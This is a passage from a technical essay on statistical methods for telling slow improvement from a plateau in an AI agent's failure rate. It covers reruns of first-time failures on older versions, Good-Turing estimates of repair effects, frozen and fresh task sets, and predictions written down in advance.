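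A correct count of first-time failures doesn't show whether they have only just become possible or were possible all along and hadn't yet occurred. If every fix works, nearly all failures are first-time ones, whether the agent is improving slowly or has reached a plateau because new types of failure keep arising. The number per 1,000 tasks falls during slow improvement and stays level at a plateau, but the two can look alike over a short record.

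A more direct check is to rerun each first-time failure on an older version. If the older version also fails, and the situation could have arisen before, the failure was already part of the long tail. If the older version succeeds, an update probably introduced the problem. If the situation depends on something that didn't exist earlier, such as a redesigned website, the failure comes from a change outside the agent. For example, if 40 first-time failures appear in 20,000 tasks, an older version handles ten of them, and another ten come from recent outside changes, then new types of failure are causing about one failure per 1,000 tasks. The other 20 failures are evidence of a long tail. Each rerun needs several attempts, because an erratic agent may succeed once by luck.

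### Do fixed failures come back?

Slow improvement also requires fixes that last, but waiting to see whether any one rare failure returns takes too long. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the developer would need 300,000 tasks without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the fix had any effect (by the rule of three).

Recreating the situation is much faster. If the agent handles 300 recreated versions without failing, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. If the situation arises once in 100,000 tasks, it would then cause at most one failure per ten million tasks. The versions have to vary as real cases do, because a narrow patch may handle an exact copy of the original incident but fail when a date or street layout changes.

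Testers can also assess many repairs together by comparing later failures with the number expected without repairs. Developers repair what has recently failed, and some of those failures would have become less frequent anyway. According to Good-Turing theory, failure types that occurred once in a period will together cause about 2*f*₂ failures in the next period of equal length if nobody repairs them, where *f*₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. In the example with 60 types seen once and 15 seen twice, that is 30 failures, down from 60. An owner who compared 30 with 60 would wrongly conclude that useless repairs had halved the problem. If the repaired types instead caused three failures, the repairs would have prevented about 90% of the 30 expected.

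Pan and colleagues propose recording every failure along with the exposure, software version and corrective action, so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after a repair. They count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair. No public record of this kind exists for language-model agents, or for Waymo's failures to stop for school buses.

A low recurrence rate can have causes other than good repairs. The owner may have stopped giving the agent the kind of task that failed, or staff may have filed a returning failure under a new name. Counting how many times each failure could have occurred helps avoid mistaking a change in tasks for a repair. Staff are less likely to mislabel a returning failure if they don't know which repairs have been made.

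### The same tasks for every version

A frozen set of tasks, which stays the same from one version to the next, removes changes in the task mix from the comparison. It is most useful with separate scores for common and rare cases, because an overall failure rate can fall while the rare cases stay where they are. Suppose that rare cases make up 2% of an agent's work:

| Version | Failures on common cases | Failures on rare cases | Overall failure rate |
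|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Newer | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Newest | 0.01% | 20% | 0.4% |

The overall failure rate drops by almost two-thirds between the first two versions. But the rare cases alone contribute 0.4 percentage points, so the rate is already close to the lowest it can reach unless the agent improves on them.

Testing rare cases separately also takes far fewer runs. If a later version cut the failure rate on rare cases from 20% to 10%, a tester could detect this with about 200 rare tasks per version. The same improvement would lower the overall rate from 0.5% to 0.3%, and detecting that would take about 15,500 tasks from the ordinary mix per version.

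The task set has to stay complete, though test makers are tempted to remove tasks that every model solves or to repeat only the interesting ones. Zhao calculated how choosing repeated tasks by difficulty would affect his measure of whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task. When the true value was 1, meaning a constant hazard, two kinds of selection produced values of 1.14 and 1.73, which would wrongly suggest a falling hazard. Removing tasks that all other models solve, or that none do, generally distorts his measure as well.

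Faulty answer keys in a frozen task set produce a false floor in the failure rate, as in SWE-bench Verified, so someone has to check the tasks that every version fails. Developers may also train the agent on the tasks or fix its failures on them one by one, and its score then improves more than its actual work does. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but a company that tests every release on them will still gradually adapt its agent to them.

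A frozen test set also can't contain situations that arose after it was frozen, so testers need a second set, newly drawn from current use, and they should run both an old version of the agent and the new one on it. Suppose an older agent fails on 2% of last year's tasks and 6% of this year's, while its successor fails on 1% and 3%. The successor has halved the failure rate on both sets, and the work has become harder. If testers compared only the older agent's 2% on last year's tasks with the successor's 3% on this year's, the successor would look less reliable.

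If the failure rate keeps falling on frozen tasks but stays level on fresh ones, new situations are probably arriving as fast as developers deal with old ones. If updates are causing the new failures, later versions will also fail some frozen tasks that earlier versions solved.

### What each test would show

The tests work best together because the two kinds of floor produce the same overall failure rates. A floor from recurring failures includes failures whose repairs didn't hold and failures caused by ambiguous requests or missing information, which may be impossible to fix by changing the agent.

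| Test | Slow approach | Floor from recurring failures | Floor from new failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend test on recent failures | Finds a fall, if there are enough failures | Finds no fall | Finds no fall |
| Crow-AMSAA exponent *b* | Stays below 1 | Moves towards 1 | Moves towards 1 |
| Doubling exposure, with effort kept up | Cuts failures by about the same factor or more | Cuts them by less each time | Cuts them by less each time |
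| First-time failure types | Fewer per 1,000 tasks | A shrinking share of failures | A steady number per 1,000 tasks |
| First-time failures rerun on an older version | The older version usually fails too | Few to rerun | The older version often succeeds, or the situation is new |
| Failures after a repair | Seldom return | Often return, or have no repair | Seldom return |
| Rare cases in the frozen set | Failure rate keeps falling | Failure rate levels off above zero | Keeps falling, unless updates break old tasks |
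| Fresh tasks from current use | Failure rate keeps falling | Failure rate levels off | Failure rate levels off |

The measurements in the first three rows can show that improvement is running out, but only those in the other rows can show why. If the same failures recur, the agent's owner should look at the quality of repairs or the information the agent receives. If new types of failure keep appearing at a steady rate, the owner needs faster repairs, fewer disruptive updates or a more stable environment.

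### Predictions written down in advance

Anyone can fit either a plateau or slow improvement to a finished record, so a fair test must state both predictions before the data arrive. The team first writes down the target, the unit of exposure, what counts as a failure and who will judge it. It sets aside the frozen tasks, fixes the rules for drawing fresh ones and sorting failures into types, and saves a working copy of each version of the agent. It also records how much development effort it plans, because both predictions assume continued effort.

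Next, the team writes each prediction as a numerical curve and finds when the curves will be far enough apart to distinguish with the number of runs it can make. The agent at the start of this section gets a new version every three months, so version 6 arrives after 18 months. If the team then runs it once on each of 1,000 unrelated tasks, the slow-improvement curve predicts 10 failures and the plateau curve about 23. The team can decide beforehand that 15 or fewer failures will count against the plateau and 16 or more against this slow curve. If either curve is right, the result will wrongly count against it about 5% of the time. Fewer than four failures or more than 33 would fit neither curve.

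Sixteen or more failures would still not establish a plateau, because the power-law curve predicts about 21 failures in the same test. The protocol therefore has to include that curve and set a later date for testing it. At version 10, after 30 months, the power law predicts about 35 failures in 2,600 tasks, and the plateau predicts 53. If the company can't wait that long or run that many tasks, it should say at the outset that its test can reject only the faster of the two slow-improvement curves.

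The team should keep to those dates. If it tests five successive versions and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 23% chance of at least one. Small tests before those dates are still useful for catching dangerous failures, but the team shouldn't use them to decide early which curve is right. If developers replace the underlying model or cut their effort before the date arrives, the original curves no longer apply, and the team has to state new ones.

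Ten failures at version 6 would be good evidence that the agent's failure rate has fallen below the supposed 2% floor, but the rate could still have a floor at 0.5%. If the owner's target is 0.1%, the next two predictions to compare should be a plateau at 0.5% and a continued fall below it, using a larger test at a later date.
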